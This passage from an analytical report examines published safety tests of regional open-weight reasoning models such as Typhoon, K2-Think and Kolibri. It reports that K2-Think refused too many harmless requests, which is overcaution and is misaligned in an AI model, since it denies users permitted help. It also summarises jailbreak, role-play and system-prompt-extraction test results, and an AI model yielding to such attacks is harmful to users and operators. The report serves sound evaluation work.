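$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs, $m$ the number for each request and $\rho$ a measure of how alike the results for one request are. The paper gives no value for $\rho$. With a modest 0.1, the 750 outputs are worth about $750 / 8.4 \approx 89$ independent ones. The standard error of the difference between Typhoon and Llama 3 8B would then be about 6 percentage points, so the gap of 18 points would still be fairly convincing. The gaps between Qwen2 7B, Typhoon and Exaone would mean nothing.

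With so few requests, the choice of each one also affects the results. The two on sensitive history ask for an argument that colonialism was a positive force and for a historical defence of slavery, which some people would consider legitimate exercises for a debating class. These two requests account for 150 of the 750 outputs, so a model that answered only them could reach a 20 per cent attack success rate, higher than either Llama model's total.

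The team also reviewed the developers' documentation and found no safety measures described for Typhoon or Nordic-Llama3. The technical reports for Ministral, Qwen2, HyperClovaX and Exaone did address safety. Documentation was a poor guide to the test results, since Ministral did worst of all even though its report addressed safety, and Typhoon did about as well as Exaone with no documented measures. The team adds that it is unclear whether measures described for one version carry over to the next.

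This is good evidence that some regional models from 2024 were easy to misuse, but much weaker evidence that their developers rarely tested them, since most of the regional developers in the study had written something about safety.

### K2-Think, a distilled model with published weaknesses

Two regional reasoning models show that developers can do much more safety testing. SK Telecom ran a Korean red-team test on A.X K2, though that model is far too large for a single accelerator. K2-Think, released in September 2025 by a university in the United Arab Emirates, has 32 billion parameters and fits on one. It is also a distilled model. Its developers started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, the same weights that DeepSeek used for its 32B student, and trained it on a public dataset of reasoning traces and answers distilled from another model (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *K2-Think*). They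 then used reinforcement learning on about 92,000 problems with checkable answers.

The team tested the result on 23 public safety benchmarks, taking 100 cases from each. The table gives the share of safe responses.

| Area (number of benchmarks) | Average (per cent) | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (7) | 83 | 99, harmful questions | 49, physical safety |
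| Staying safe over a conversation (3) | 89 | 99, unsafe dialogue | 73, contested conversations |
| Cybersecurity and data protection (3) | 56 | 86, leaks of personal information | 35, attempts to extract the system prompt |
| Resisting jailbreaks (10) | 72 | 96, harmful worked examples | 37, instructions hidden in another task |

K2-Think responded safely to only 47 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks and 43 per cent of attacks that tell the model to play a character without rules. With 100 cases, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points. Both results are therefore clearly weaknesses, but small differences between benchmarks may be due to chance.

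K2-Think's average across the four areas is 75 per cent, which Cheng and colleagues call a solid baseline, but the average isn't much use to someone choosing a model. K2-Think did well on refusals and conversations, which would matter most to a school, and badly in the area that would matter to a company connecting it to internal systems.

K2-Think scored 56 per cent on HarmBench, which its developers interpret as trouble recognising cyber and physical risks. DeepSeek's team attributed R1's similar score largely to copyright violations. K2-Think's result may have the same explanation, and a breakdown by type of request would show whether it does.

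K2-Think gave safe responses to at least 95 per cent of cases in four of the seven refusal benchmarks, even though the paper describes no training stage devoted to safety and the starting model was a pretrained one that had not been through Alibaba's chat training. The safe responses presumably result from the distilled dataset, which included general chat as well as mathematics and code, or from the pretraining data. Determining which would require testing the starting model and examining the dataset for refusals.

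The published tests also leave three gaps. First, the team didn't run the same safety tests on any other model. Without results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the matched baseline, a reader can't tell whether 47 per cent on cyberattacks is worse than a user would get from that model.

It is also unclear what the K2-Think team tested. On its website, K2-Think works with other models. One writes a plan before K2-Think starts to reason, and another compares three of its responses and picks the best. The safety section calls K2-Think both a model and a reasoning system, and it doesn't specify whether the other models were running during the tests. Someone who downloads only the 32-billion-parameter model may therefore get different results.

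The last gap is over-refusal. None of the 23 benchmarks is described as testing for it, but the university later acknowledged that this version had refused too many harmless requests. A high safety score may partly reflect this over-refusal.

### The successor

That acknowledgement appears in *K2 Think V2* (2026), an announcement from the same university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The new version has 70 billion parameters and no longer depends on Alibaba's weights. The university built it by further training its own chat model, K2-V2 Instruct, with reinforcement learning.

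The university reports safety rates of 98.2 per cent for violent, hateful, criminal and medical content, 98.0 per cent for misinformation and deception, 97.3 per cent for discrimination and toxicity, and 83.0 per cent for privacy and physical safety. It labels the risk in this last area "critical" in its announcement, but describes the performance as satisfactory in the accompanying text. The label is the safer guide for anyone who plans to give the model access to personal records.

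The model refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write software exploits, which MBZUAI describes as an improvement of more than 66 per cent on previous releases. The announcement doesn't give the earlier figure, so the result is hard to compare with the 47 per cent in the first paper, which came from a benchmark with a different name. MBZUAI also reports that over-refusal is resolved, but the summary gives no number.

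MBZUAI attributes the high scores to the safety behaviour of K2-V2 Instruct. That is plausible, but the later reinforcement learning could have weakened that behaviour. Developers often include a penalty in such training, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to keep the model close to its starting point, but the K2 team removed it. The announcement gives no safety scores for K2-V2 Instruct alongside the new ones, so readers can't tell whether safety declined.

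The university also tested how the model handles matters specific to certain regions and cultures. Advocates of local testing want this kind of test, but the announcement doesn't list the regions or languages.

An outside company, Artificial Analysis, also evaluated K2 Think V2 on benchmarks of general ability, including how often the model invents facts. It found that the hallucination rate fell from 89 per cent in K2-V2 to 52 per cent in K2 Think V2. Hallucinations can cause everyday harm, since an invented drug dose can hurt someone who asked a question the model had no reason to refuse. But the evaluation didn't test how the model responds to harmful requests, and the safety rates above are the university's own.

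### Kolibri and the question of ancestry

The German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a newer regional model, on 3 October 2026. In *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, an engineer's introduction to the model, Kumar (2026) explains that it works in German and English and uses about 3.5 billion of its 78.1 billion parameters for each token. Aleph Alpha trained it from scratch in Germany and Finland. In 8-bit form, the weights take up about 78 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for the key-value cache on an 80-gigabyte card, so people with one such card would probably run a 4-bit copy.

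Aleph Alpha used other developers' models to prepare Kolibri's training data, although Kolibri is not distilled in the usual sense. According to Kumar, the company used Google's Gemma 4 to rephrase English web pages and Mistral's NeMo to rephrase German ones. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to label data for the quality filters. Aleph Alpha lists all this on the model card, which is more than most developers do. The company had also measured political bias in Chinese open models and filtered its data for it. Disclosure can help with testing, because a tester who knows that a Chinese model shaped the data knows to check for that bias.

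European law adds little pressure to test. Kolibri saw about 24 trillion tokens in training, so the rule of six operations per active parameter for each token gives

$$6 \times (3.46 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 5 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations},$$

a twentieth of the amount at which the EU's strictest rules begin. Aleph Alpha has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but a signature is not a safety result.

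A thorough test of Kolibri would be larger than the model's size suggests. Users can turn reasoning off or choose one of three levels, and A.X K2's results showed how much that choice can matter. Testing all four settings in two languages means covering eight combinations, or sixteen if the tester also includes a 4-bit copy.

In the table comparing the three models, "Not established" means the question is still open. Aleph Alpha's 189-page technical report may well contain safety results.

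| | K2-Think | K2 Think V2 | Kolibri 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| Country | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | Germany |
| Parameters (billions) | 32 | 70 | 78.1 |
| Weights at 8 bits (gigabytes) | 32 | 70 | 78 |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained | K2-V2 Instruct | none |
| Distilled | yes, from a public dataset | no teacher named | no, but other models rewrote or labelled data |
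| Developer's safety tests | 23 benchmarks, 100 cases each | rates in four areas, and regional red-teaming | not established |
| Language of the tests | apparently English, with one multilingual set of jailbreaks | not named | not established |
| Outside safety tester | none named | none named | not established |

Three models, two of them from one university, show that some regional developers publish safety tests, but not how common testing is. To find that out, someone would have to draw a random sample of regional reasoning models, search each developer's reports in both the local language and English, and ask the developers about unpublished tests. A sample of twelve models would give only a rough answer. If six had published tests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

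Some regional releases are not yet ready for this kind of test. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) introduces Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter pretrained model. It has had no chat training, so its refusal rate would mean little, and the safety of any assistant built on it will depend largely on whoever trains it further. The Soofi team plans to publish the weights and a full breakdown of the training data by source. A later developer could then test the starting model and the finished assistant on the same prompts, which nobody has done for the smaller models distilled from R1.

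### Developers' tests and outside tests

Most of the results for regional reasoning models above come from the developers themselves. SK Telecom wrote its own prompts for A.X K2, and the K2 team chose its own benchmarks. Developers who test their own models can select tests on which those models do well. Both developers nevertheless published figures that make their models look bad, which is a reason to take their other results seriously. But even an honest developer may change its benchmarks between versions, as the K2 team seems to have done, and then outsiders can't check whether an improvement is real.

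Open weights make outside testing easier because researchers can download a model without asking permission. Casper and colleagues cite the independent safety research that followed R1's release. The R1 students have had several outside tests, including the Chinese-language one by China Unicom, a company that might use such models but did not make them. However, researchers tend to study famous models. They are much less likely to study a Thai or Norwegian model with a few thousand users, even though those users may have no other source of safety results.

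Safety testers also face legal and practical obstacles. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith testers alone, and some impose legal terms or technical barriers that hinder them. Testing is also difficult because there are so many models. Sites such as Hugging Face struggle even to find the models that break their rules, and repeating a fine-tuning attack on thousands of models would be expensive. A program like the one built by Mamirov and colleagues can check documentation for about six cents a model and could point testers towards releases with no published results, but it can't replace the tests.

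Outside testers make mistakes too. Kyubyung Chae and colleagues acknowledge that they were limited by using only ten requests and one attack tool, and the team that tested the 70B R1 student called it DeepSeek-R1 in its paper's title. Developers would help most by publishing their prompts and settings so that outsiders could repeat the tests and add their own. Thinking Machines Lab gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, but a university or a small company may struggle to arrange the same.

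Public institutes could fill some of this gap. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how well the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 performs hacking tasks. However, that model is much too large to run on one accelerator, and the test covered its abilities, not its behaviour in any particular language.

### Testing in the users' language

Kyubyung Chae and colleagues tested knowledge and writing in six languages, but their published harmful requests are all in English, and they don't mention translating them for the attacks. The best-known result about the safety of these regional models therefore probably applies only to English. Someone using Typhoon in Thai could face a higher or lower risk than the 34 per cent figure suggests.

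Translating the requests would be a start. K2-Think's tests included one set of jailbreaks in several languages, on which it responded safely 83 per cent of the time. But translated requests still reflect the concerns of the people who first wrote them. Instead of the general request to justify colonialism, a Korean tester might ask the model to defend Japanese rule over Korea, and a French tester might ask about Algeria. These requests would test whether the model recognises a specific local controversy, which the general one can't. SK Telecom's prompts for A.X K2 and the Chinese benchmark that China Unicom used were written for their own languages from the start.

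Local tests can also mislead, as Qwen's Swahili results did, when a model seems safe only because it can't write the language. Thai speakers rated Llama 3 8B's fluency 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, and Typhoon's 3 out of 5. If someone ran the jailbreak test in Thai, Llama might produce fewer harmful answers because more of its answers were unusable. Typhoon would then look more dangerous partly because its developers had taught it Thai successfully. A fair comparison would have Thai speakers count the incoherent answers separately.
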